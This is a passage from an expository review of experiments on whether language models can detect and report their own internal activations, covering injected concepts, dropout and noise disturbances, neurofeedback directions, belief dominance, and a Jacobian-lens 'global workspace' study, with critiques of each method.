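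Fornasiere and colleagues used a coin toss to check their yes-or-no test. They showed a model one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed its activations. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest strengths they used, most models said yes at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and 95.9 per cent for noise. Llama 3.1 8B was among the three that did less well. When the researchers asked whether a coin had landed on heads, the answers mostly reflected each model's usual preference for "yes" or "no". The coin question is a more sensitive control than a question about an obvious fact, and the results suggest that some models detect these disturbances.

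Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, could locate disturbances almost perfectly but rarely said that one had occurred. The researchers traced much of this to a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, after which the model answered "no" more often to any question without a clear answer. A yes-or-no test alone would have badly underestimated what the model could detect.

A disturbed sentence might also stand out because the model assigns its words a low probability. The researchers checked this by showing models the same sentence twice and disturbing the activations on one copy. In most models, the disturbed copy did not have a lower probability, and when it came second, its probability was usually higher than without the disturbance. The researchers suggest that models may instead track how far activations are from what is normal at that layer and position, but do not settle the question.

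If they are right, the models are detecting anomalies in their activations, not in the text. By the definition of access given earlier, such a model has access to which sentence's activations are unusual. This holds even though ordinary attention carries the information, because any report about an earlier state has to use attention. It is harder to tell whether the model represents the anomaly as something about its own processing.

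### Separate heads for whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parts of the network that produce such reports. They gave the model a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so it could not infer the injection from its own reply. The table gives the results, in per cent, when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order.

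| Model | Found an injected concept | Found a random vector of the same length | Said "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 93.3 |

The results depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama found only 35.7 per cent of the injections and correctly answered "none" for 4 of 30 lists without an injection. Even so, all three models did better with every set of labels than the 10 per cent expected from guessing a position.

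Random vectors didn't make the models report a position more often than they did without any injection. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector, which should respond to any large enough disturbance. The comparison with concepts is not quite fair, because they chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, then kept the 300 concepts from a large vocabulary that the models located best. They did not select the random vectors similarly. Still, the result shows that length alone isn't enough, since 600 random vectors of the right length almost never worked.

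Fornasiere's models may have located random noise so well because the noise covered a whole sentence and entered at every layer, whereas Zou and colleagues added one vector to one word at one layer. Fornasiere's models also had to choose between two sentences, while Zou's could answer "none". A weak signal might be enough to choose between two sentences but not to report an injection at all.

To trace the circuit, Zou and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without an injection and swapped the outputs of selected attention heads between the two runs. They found two groups:

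- **Gate heads**, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports a position or says "none". The researchers selected 32 in each model, between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent of all its heads. Giving these heads their outputs from the run without an injection made the model say "none" much more often, even though the injection was still there.
- **Router heads**, in a later layer, influence which position the model reports. There were only one or two in each model. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to another word, the model's most common answer was that word.

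They then took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word on only 3 to 5 per cent. So partly separate mechanisms produce the report that an injection happened and the report of where it happened, although both groups of heads had some effect on how often the models reported a position.

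The circuit also helps explain why models locate some concepts more easily than others. Concepts that the models located well changed the gate heads' keys only 8 to 22 per cent more than concepts they located poorly, but the heads' queries responded to these changes 20 to 80 per cent more strongly. A model can therefore fail to report a large disturbance that points in a direction these heads don't respond to.

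Zou and colleagues see the gate as indirect evidence of metacognition, because it regulates whether the model reports information about the position. This counts against the simplest kind of causal bypass, in which that information would lead directly to an answer. But many searches of a text would also need one process for detecting a match and another for locating it. If someone asked the model which of ten words is an animal, or "none", similar heads might produce the answer. Testing the same heads on that question would show whether any of this circuit is specific to the model's own states.

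Zou and colleagues also ran a control in which they injected nothing and instead replaced one of the ten words with a random word or the name of a concept. The models rarely chose the replaced word, at most 11.1 per cent of the time. But the lists already consisted of unrelated words, so the replacement would hardly have stood out, and this control doesn't settle the question either.

### Telling dropout from noise

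Fornasiere and colleagues also disturbed models' activations on one sentence and asked the models whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Most of the eight models did slightly better than chance overall, but only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both kinds as the disturbance grew stronger.

Even for Qwen3-32B, the effect was small with these two words. The model strongly preferred the answer "dropout", which it gave on 95.8 per cent of dropout trials at the lowest strength and 99.0 per cent at the highest. Over the same range, its accuracy on noise trials rose from 4.4 to 14.5 per cent, and its average accuracy across the two kinds of trial rose from about 50 to 57 per cent. The evidence was better when the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter", between which the model had no strong preference. With these labels, it correctly identified noise up to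 86.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers tried about 50 other pairs of labels, including "X/Y" and "vanilla/chocolate", to test whether dropout happens to make one word more likely and noise another, whatever the words mean. None gave the same pattern, so a coincidence is unlikely. But one of these pairs was "blanking/fuzzing", which describes the two disturbances about as well as "masking/jitter" does. If the model understood what had happened to its activations, this pair should have worked too.

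Models could also learn the difference from examples in the prompt. The researchers disturbed some sentences, told the model which kind each was, and then tested it on a new one. Most models improved with more examples, and three averaged more than 75 per cent accuracy, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed at chance. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels in the examples, which again suggests that they already associated the right words with the disturbances before seeing any examples.

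Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a simple probe should easily be able to tell dropout from noise. They can't yet explain how a model could connect the difference to the right words, since, according to the models' technical reports, neither kind of disturbance was part of their training. The result also comes from only two closely related models, so reporting the type of a disturbance is the least well established of these abilities.

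### When only the prompt pushes the model

In their trials with a strange prompt and no injection, Singh and colleagues pushed models towards a concept with lines such as "You are obsessed with rivers. Everything you want to say somehow relates to rivers." They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B. In one version, the model could answer only whether there had been an injection. In another, it could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt.

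When the only options were an injection or nothing, Llama 70B and Gemma told injected trials from ordinary ones better than chance. But when a manipulated prompt was the third option, none of the four models reliably told injections from manipulated prompts. Under one wording, Llama 70B attributed injected trials to an injection and to the prompt about equally often. In one set of results, Gemma reported an injection in 48.5 per cent of the prompt-only trials, but in only 10.9 per cent of the trials that had one.

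Singh and colleagues conclude that these models could have succeeded in the original test by detecting anything irregular. They add that in some cases a model may just prefer one of the options. We can learn little from Qwen's failure because Qwen didn't reproduce the original detection result.

The test may also be too hard in one respect. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts probably produce activations very similar to injected ones, so even a model with good access to its current state might be unable to tell where that state came from. The test may be too easy in another respect, because anyone who reads "You are obsessed with rivers" can see without introspecting that the prompt is manipulative. A model that calls this prompt an injection has ignored evidence in the text, and it may also have taken the sentence as a description of an injected thought.

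The confusion suggests that models can't reliably tell what caused an unusual state, but it doesn't show that they have no access to their activations. The forced choices are better evidence of access, because they don't depend on the model saying yes. Llama 3.1 8B detected nothing by Hahami's measure, but 88 per cent of the time it could still pick out which of ten sentences had been altered. For early injections, its answers therefore depend on where the disturbance is and how strong it is, not just on whether something is unusual. The two Qwen models may also have some access to the type of disturbance.

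None of these experiments shows that a model represents the disturbance as a change in its own processing. Researchers could test this more directly by combining the methods of Hahami and Singh. They would give a model ten sentences, alter the model's activations on one, and put an obviously strange phrase in another. In separate runs, they would then ask the model which sentence has strange wording and which one it processed abnormally. A model that only looks for anomalies would tend to give the same answer to both questions.

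## Which directions in activation space a model can learn to report

Injected concepts and added noise put a model into states it would rarely reach on its own, so a model that fails to report them might still be able to report the states that arise when it reads an ordinary sentence. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested this without altering the activations. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained models to explain their activations.) They wanted to know why models can report some of their steps but not others. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described how it rounded down 5 × √0.64 but not how it added 36 and 59.

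### Labels made from activations

The method comes from neuroscience. In a neurofeedback experiment on fear, researchers might show someone pictures of spiders, convert the person's brain activity into a single fear score, and display the score while the person tries to lower it.

Li and colleagues converted a language model's activations into a score in a similar way. They averaged the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of a sentence, then measured how far this average lay along a chosen direction w. Sentences above the median got the label 1, and the rest got 0:

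```
score = w · (average activation over the sentence)
label = 1 if score > median score, otherwise 0
```

The following example uses invented activations with three numbers each, whereas those in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096. Direction A is (0.6, 0.8, 0), B is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). The table gives each sentence's scores along A, B and C, followed by its label.

| Sentence | Activation | A | B | C |
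|---|---|---|---|---|
| I told my baby I loved her when she cried | (3, 2, 2) | 3.4 → 1 | 1.2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| I told my baby I hated her when she cried | (2, −1, −1) | 0.4 → 0 | 2.2 → 1 | −1 → 0 |
| I returned the wallet I found | (1, 3, −2) | 3.0 → 1 | −1.0 → 0 | −2 → 0 |
| I kept the wallet I found | (−1, 1, 1) | 0.2 → 0 | −1.4 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Direction A separates good behaviour from bad, and direction B separates babies from wallets. Direction C groups loving a baby with keeping a wallet, which have nothing obvious in common.

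The prompt describes each label as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", then gives a list of labelled sentences and a new one for the model to label. It doesn't include the direction or the scores themselves. For direction A, the new sentence might be "I read my sister's diary", and the right label would presumably be 0.

The real sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The researchers used 600 sentences to find directions and another 600 for the tests. At each layer, they used logistic regression to find the morality direction, which best separates acceptable from unacceptable actions. They found other directions by principal component analysis. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction with the most remaining variation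 at right angles to all the earlier ones. Most components were weakly related or unrelated to the morality direction.

### A small reportable space

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the morality direction quickly and reported it better than any of the principal components. It also had substantial success with the components, especially the early ones, which explain more of the variation. A linear classifier that read the activations did much better than Llama on each direction, so the activations contained information that Llama failed to report.

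Li and colleagues infer that the directions a model can report span a "metacognitively reportable space" with far fewer dimensions than its activations have. (The J-space is another proposal for a reportable subset.)

The researchers estimated the number of dimensions only for a related ability, control. They asked the model to write a new sentence in the style of label 0 or label 1, then compared how far this moved its activations along the target direction with the average movement along other directions. Movement along the target was larger than this average for components 1 to 32 and smaller for components 128 to 512. They conclude that the space the model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, 1 to 3 per cent of Llama's 4,096. The estimate is coarse because they tested no components between the 32nd and the 128th. A model may also be able to report more or fewer directions than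 it can control.

This looks like direct evidence of partial introspection, because only the direction changed while the model, the prompt and the method stayed the same. But it counts as introspection only if Llama used its activations to work out what the labels meant.

### Guessing the labels from the text

Anyone who reads the four sentences in the table can guess how direction A or B would label a new one. Singh and colleagues tested whether the same kind of guessing could explain Llama's success.

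For the principal components, they trained a linear probe on the average of the starting vectors of a sentence's tokens. No layer has processed these vectors, so the average reflects which words the sentence contains but not how the model understood them. With the same number of labelled sentences as Llama had in its prompt, the probe predicted the first component's labels at least as well as Llama did. Results for other components were similar. A component that seems to have no meaning may reflect the topic or length of a sentence.

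*Masked by Consensus* distinguishes public from private information in a model's activations. Public information, such as the topic of a question, is what any model could extract from the text. Private information includes whether the model recalled a fact. The probe's success shows that public information was enough for the component labels.

For the morality direction, Singh and colleagues shuffled the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels before running the logistic regression. The regression still produced a direction along which every sentence had a definite position, but the direction no longer corresponded to morality. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The larger Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen2.5 model gave similar results.

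Li and colleagues claim that their method lets researchers specify exactly which internal state a report is supposed to be about. They explicitly do not claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. Specifying the state is an advantage, but a correct label doesn't show that the model used that state to produce it.

### Why a meaningless direction is the critical case

If a model learned to label new sentences along direction C, no rule about the sentences' content would explain its success. An outsider could produce the same labels only by reading the model's activations or running the model. Success on direction A is much weaker evidence of introspection, because a model that reads its own activations would give the same answers as one that reads only the text.

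This also undermines the comparison between directions. A model that can introspect only on directions that are meaningful or explain a lot of variation would do well on morality, fairly well on early components and badly on late ones. A model with no introspection might show the same pattern, because morality and the early components are probably also the easiest to guess from the text. The "metacognitive space" could therefore consist of directions whose activations can be inferred from the sentences, rather than directions the model can observe.

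Failure on a meaningless direction is weaker evidence than success would be, because the model has to infer the direction in a 4,096-dimensional space from at most a few hundred examples. Even a classifier with full access to the activations might not manage that for an arbitrary direction. Training one on the shuffled directions, with the same number of examples, would show how much of Llama's failure comes from a lack of access. Arbitrary directions may also be too low-level to count as objects of introspection, as Song and colleagues suggested for single neurons. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't show that every version of the test must fail.

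### Holding the text constant

Two later studies tested whether models can control such scores when the text gives no help. Aoki and colleagues made each of four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they showed the model a score computed from its activations, which it had to raise. Someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score measured. The models showed small effects in some settings but no consistent control.

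In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) first let models write their own sentences. The researchers used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Some models changed their own scores considerably, but other models of similar competence changed those scores just as much by writing sentences for them. So a model can learn from feedback which sentences raise a score, even if the score has no obvious meaning and belongs to another model.

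When the models could not choose the sentence, seven of ten showed no control. The other three moved their scores in the right direction by at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Word choice can't explain this effect, so it is better evidence of privileged access than the much larger effects seen when models wrote freely. But a model that can slightly shift an internal state may still be unable to report it.

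### Which of two beliefs is stronger

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models about a state that affects their behaviour more than an arbitrary direction does. They gave a model a false claim followed by a question, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat. Who manufactured Infiniti QX?" The model has learned that Nissan manufactured it, so its activations may represent both companies while it reasons about the question. The researchers call these representations beliefs because they guide the answer, whether or not the model treats them as true.

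To measure how dominant the Fiat belief was, they took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted each one into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They counted an activation as encoding Fiat if the model went on to mention Fiat. A belief's dominance is the share of activations, across layers and positions, that encode it. The belief that ranked as more dominant on this measure matched the model's final answer 90 per cent of the time, compared with 73.6 per cent for a measure based on the logit lens.

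The researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high. They showed each model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label new ones. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the true answer's dominance and 54 per cent for the false answer's. Gemma 3 27B scored 48 and 42 per cent. On a second task, which involved working out what a pronoun refers to, Gemma still scored above chance, but Llama's score was not significantly above chance.

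The models' task was closer to predicting their own behaviour than to observing their current activations. The labels came from earlier runs in which the models had reasoned for dozens of tokens, but in the test they had to give a label immediately. They therefore had to estimate how strongly they would represent each answer if they reasoned about the question.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the models were using only the text. In the first, Llama and Gemma each predicted labels computed from their own activations and from the other's. On 356 questions where the two models' beliefs differed, each predicted its own labels better than the other's. But the researchers selected only questions where Gemma strongly favoured one answer and Llama did not, so a general habit of giving extreme labels in Gemma, or moderate ones in Llama, might have helped each model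 predict its own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage in a comparison of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. After training on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well.

In the second test, the researchers left the question unchanged and injected an activation that encoded the false answer. The table shows how often (in per cent) each model gave the labels "low" and "high" before and after the injection.

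| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, false answer | 54 → 20 | 17 → 47 |
| Gemma, true answer | 48 → 58 | 35 → 23 |
| Llama, false answer | 64 → 40 | 7 → 24 |
| Llama, true answer | 23 → 73 | 36 → 5 |

All the changes were in the expected direction. On average, the injection moved the labels by 0.52 on the three-point scale, while an equally strong injection of an unrelated belief moved them by 0.09. Disturbing the activations therefore does not by itself explain the shift.

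### What the names alone can predict

Singh and colleagues replied with another probe. They gave it the starting vectors of two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", or "Nissan" and "Fiat", but no information about the question or whether the claim came from an encyclopedia or an anonymous post. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the models, in per cent.

| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
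|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Probe on true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

They suggest that the labels partly reflect how common the names are. A model may hold more firmly to facts about things its training text mentioned often.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 450 labelled questions, while the models had only 30 examples. The result shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels this well, but not that the models used that information. Still, the models' accuracy is no longer evidence of privileged access.

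The probe does not directly explain why each model predicted itself better than the other. Each model might estimate a belief's dominance from how familiar the names are to it, and the two models might be familiar with different names. Each would then be using a rough internal signal of familiarity rather than the belief's dominance itself.

The injection result also holds up in part, because the names in the text stayed the same, so reading the text cannot explain why the labels changed. But an activation that encodes Fiat could make the model process the question as if Fiat were more prominent in it. Any estimate based on the names would then change too, just as changing a model's sentiment representation changes its judgment of a restaurant review. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could produce the shift without any separate monitoring. They could test this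 by repeating the injection with examples labelled by how famous the false answer is. If those labels changed just as much, the original shift would not be specific to reports about beliefs.

They also looked for signs that a model uses information about conflict between its beliefs, which would be stronger evidence of monitoring than a correct label. They counted a conflict as strong when the model represented both answers strongly and about equally. When they told Llama to trust the user, it accepted the false claim in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict ones. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, it accepted the claim in 11 per cent of low-conflict cases and 7 per cent of high-conflict ones. They then artificially raised the conflict in cases where Llama had first answered correctly. This made it switch to the false answer 10.3 per cent of the time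 when told to trust the user, and 1.4 per cent when told to trust itself.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that the injection alone can't explain this difference, since it was the same in both cases. But a model that has just read an instruction to trust the user is probably already closer to accepting the false claim, so the same injection would change its answer more often even if nothing in the model detected a conflict.

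## The part of a model's activations that it can put into words

Most of the experiments described so far begin with a state that researchers chose, such as an injected concept or a disturbed sentence, and test whether a model can report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team instead looked for whatever in a model's activations tends to come out as words, then tested what else it does. They conclude that Claude models have a small set of representations that the models can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing that they can't. If the researchers are right, the mixed results on introspection may follow a general pattern.

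### Access consciousness and the global workspace

The study takes its framework from research on human consciousness. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that a mental state is access conscious in Block's sense if it is freely available for reasoning and for the direct control of action, including speech. Because this definition concerns only what a state can be used for, researchers can ask whether a machine has such states without deciding whether it feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have feelings.

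Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is an attempt to explain how this kind of access works. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can read it. Someone standing in a kitchen can say that the kettle is boiling, decide to make tea and walk over to the kettle, because the information about it has reached the workspace. Information about how their leg muscles are keeping them upright stays within one processor, so they can't describe it.

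The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that people can report what is in the workspace because that information reaches other processors, including those that produce speech. This suggests that one could look for a workspace in a language model by finding the representations the model can report, then checking whether it also reasons with them.

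### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which directions in the residual stream make a model more likely to say a given word. Let h be the stream at one layer and position, and let z be the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. If researchers add a small vector d to h, then z changes by about

```
change in z  ≈  A d,     where A = ∂z / ∂h
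```

A, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much each number in z changes per unit of change in each number in h. Multiplying A d, the change in z, by the unembedding matrix W gives the change in the score of every word in the vocabulary.

A is different for every prompt and every pair of positions, so Gurnee and colleagues took an average. They used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, with every position in a prompt as a starting point and every position from there onwards as an end point:

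```
J          = average of A over prompts, starting positions and later positions
scores(h)  = W J h
```

This gives one matrix J for each layer. (The full method also normalises J h before applying W.) Each row of W J is a vector for one word, and the word's score depends on how far h lies along that vector. The Jacobian lens lists the words with the highest scores. Without J, the formula gives the logit lens.

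Averaging over prompts separates words that an activation could lead the model to say across many prompts from words that it brings about in only one. Suppose one of the 1,000 prompts tells the model to answer "bread" if a text is in French. A direction that represents French might raise the score of "bread" by 5 points in that prompt and have no effect on it in the other 999, for an average effect of 0.005. A direction that represents bread might raise the score by about 0.5 in most prompts, so its average is about a hundred times larger. The lens therefore associates "bread" with the bread direction and not the French direction, even though the French direction can also make the model say the word.

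Averaging over later positions matters too, because it lets the Jacobian lens, unlike the logit lens, count words that the activation makes more likely further on in the text. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote another of the commentaries, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the time a model has processed "Jordan", it has already retrieved basketball, but "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

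For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

### The J-space

A model has more words in its vocabulary than numbers in its activations, so the word vectors can usually be combined to produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative amounts:

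```
h  =  a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + a₂₅v₂₅  +  remainder,     with every a ≥ 0
```

The J-space is the set of all points that such short sums can reach. The J-space part of h is the sum closest to h. The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, but it is based on the finding that, in the middle layers, after about 25 word vectors, adding another typically improved the match no more than adding a random direction would.

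J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions could explain. Most of what a model computes is therefore outside J-space. The lens gave readable words only in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. In earlier layers the words were mostly noise, and in the last few layers they were mainly the next word of the output.

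### Do reports depend on the J-space?

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

This is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen these vectors for their effect on the model's output. A different representation of rugby might have worked just as well. To test this, they made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They repeated the exchange with each part, scaled to the same length, and counted how often the new answer was among the model's five most likely words.

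| What the researchers exchanged | New answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | No effect |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder had its small effect indirectly, since later layers might detect rugby in the remainder and write it into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-space values at their levels from an ordinary run, at every layer and position, the effect disappeared.

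Scaling the two parts to the same length favours the J-space part, which accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance and so is only about a quarter as long as the remainder before scaling. But the researchers also varied the injection strength in a version of the injected-thought experiment. The J-space part made the model name the concept nearly as often as the pure word vector did, while the remainder rarely did so even at several times the strength. When they held the J-space fixed, the remainder had almost no effect.

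A more basic worry is that the result is circular. The lens picks out directions that make a model say a word, so whatever is left over should be bad at making it say that word. Butlin and colleagues raise a similar point about the finding that J-space directions have unusually wide effects inside the network. The best reply is that the J-space also matters when the model says a different word from the one the researchers changed, as with spiders and ants. Choosing the directions this way doesn't guarantee that. On 90 questions with an unspoken step like this, swapping the J-space part of the step's representation changed the answer to match 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

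### Injected thoughts again

The injected-thought experiment here was easier than Lindsey's original. The researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. The experiment therefore does not test whether the model noticed the injection.

When nothing was injected, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already in the J-space while the model was processing the question. This may help explain the default guesses in other experiments, such as Qwen's "apple". A false report of an injected "elephant" may still name something that was active in the model's processing.

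The researchers then injected word vectors while the model read the question. When they injected "lightning", the model named lightning, and across 100 concepts it named the injected one in most trials. The injection didn't make the model write "lightning" earlier in its reply, which is evidence against the injection constantly pushing the model towards the word. But almost any noun would fit where the model names the thought, so a weak push would have more effect there than elsewhere.

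The report also depended on a small group of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that copy J-space directions most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. When they switched these off, the rate of correct naming fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower it.

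### Counting characters without reporting the count

A model that continues a text with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of how long the current line is, so that it starts new lines in the right places. Earlier work by Gurnee and others found that models represent this length in their activations. Gurnee and colleagues used this length to test whether a model can use a quantity that is not in its J-space.

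Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of several lines and one of three tasks. In the first, the model continued the text. On one passage, it started a new line at about the right column, and the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. The researchers then altered the J-space so that every count in the forties became the corresponding count in the sixties. The model still started the new line in the same place.

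In the second task, the model had to say how many characters a line had. It answered 46, and numbers now appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The same alteration changed the answer to 65. An exact exchange would have given 66, so either the method is approximate or the model combines several nearby numbers. In a related experiment with a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41 and 43.

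In the third task, the model had to give the first letter of the count. It answered F, for "forty-six", and the alteration changed this to S. Although the model never wrote a number, numbers appeared in the J-space at even more positions than when it had to state the count. It apparently needed the count in the J-space to use it in a further step.

The researchers repeated this with 11 passages. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the alteration reliably changed its answers to the two questions but not where it broke the lines.

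The alteration exchanges the amounts of two word vectors in an activation. If neither number is noticeably present, there is little to exchange, and we would expect the line breaks to stay the same. The failure to change them is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that the model broke its lines correctly with no number in the J-space. To show that the model can't use a count in the J-space for line breaks, the researchers would have to put one there while the model continues the text.

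Gurnee and colleagues also never altered the count outside the J-space, so we don't know whether the model says "46" by using the count it keeps for line breaks or by counting again because someone asked. They describe the information as being "pulled in" to the J-space, but they acknowledge that they don't know how anything gets there. If changing the count outside the J-space changed both the line break and the answer, we would know that the answer depends on the count used for line breaks.

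### Writing Spanish while reporting French

A similar experiment with languages avoided the problem of having nothing to swap. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish that never names its language. This time "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including continuing the passage. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

The model now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages in different trials, the answers about the language changed almost every time, while the model's ability to continue the text and detect the inserted sentence was largely unaffected.

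| Task | Variable in the J-space? | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the lines | No | Breaks at the right column | Same |
| Give the line's length | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | Yes | F | S |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | Spanish | Spanish |
| Say whether the language switches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name the language | Yes | Spanish | French |
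| Name an author in the language | Yes | García Márquez | Hugo |

So a model can have a word in its J-space without using it for the task. But the researchers made the change only at the tokens of the question, not in the passage, so the model could have relied on unchanged activations from the passage to continue in Spanish, possibly including J-space ones. The tasks clearly use different sources of information, but those sources might differ in their position in the text as well as in whether they are in the J-space.

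Still, this shows that a model's report can fail to reflect the state that drives its behaviour. Something in the model kept it writing Spanish, but its answer about the language did not depend on that state. If asked which language it was working in, the model would have given a confident but wrong answer.

### Access can depend on the question

Whether the line length is in the J-space depends on the model's task. A model reports the length correctly when asked, even though its J-space would suggest otherwise while it is continuing a text. Whether a model can access information may therefore depend on the question as well as on the model's state.

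Gurnee and colleagues found the same thing with grammar and style. They put one of two questions before a passage that led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model gave a suitable adjective, "unacceptable", and the lens never showed "adjective". When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, the lens showed "adjective" at three positions in the passage. The passage was identical both times, so the question must have caused the difference. Tense, dialect, tone and other properties gave similar results.

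In these trials, the model saw the question before the passage, so it could prepare while it read. People, by contrast, are often asked to introspect on a state afterwards. A model that can name a property when warned in advance might be unable to recover it from an activation it has already computed. Asking the same question after the passage would show how much the warning matters.

Small changes in wording also have large effects. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to silently track the width of a line, the highest-ranked number in the lens was correct between 14 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the phrasing.

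### What the lens could miss

The lens has a vector only for concepts that a single token can express, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Some concepts may have no obvious word. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, but it has other problems, such as tending to show the answer too early.

A concept that the lens doesn't detect may therefore be outside the J-space, or the lens may just miss it. For example, the researchers swapped one country's vector for another's in questions about countries, such as what the capital of France is. The answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped the vectors for small numbers, the answer never changed as expected in 48 trials at the normal strength. The model may work on small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions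 that the lens identifies incorrectly.

Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model could have a true workspace that the J-space only approximates. That workspace might have a single representation for dogs, for example, where the vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". They also think the study gives strong evidence for a set of accessible representations, but that these might become accessible in unrelated ways rather than through a unified system. Partial introspection requires only that some states are accessible and others are not, whether or not the accessible ones form a workspace.

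The blank early layers are also hard to interpret. They may not yet contain anything the model can report, or the lens may not work so far from the output. Either way, a state that begins in an early layer can still affect what the model later reports, as it did when Llama 3.1 8B located disturbances in its first few layers.

Most of these results come from Anthropic's own models, so replications matter. Nanda and two students tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaging over only 25 prompts. Swapping word vectors had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. Their tests on poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes or because the model was less capable. Nanda is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens is a useful approximation to it. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure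 on a much smaller and older model, where we might not expect much of a workspace anyway.

### Dehaene and Naccache's questions

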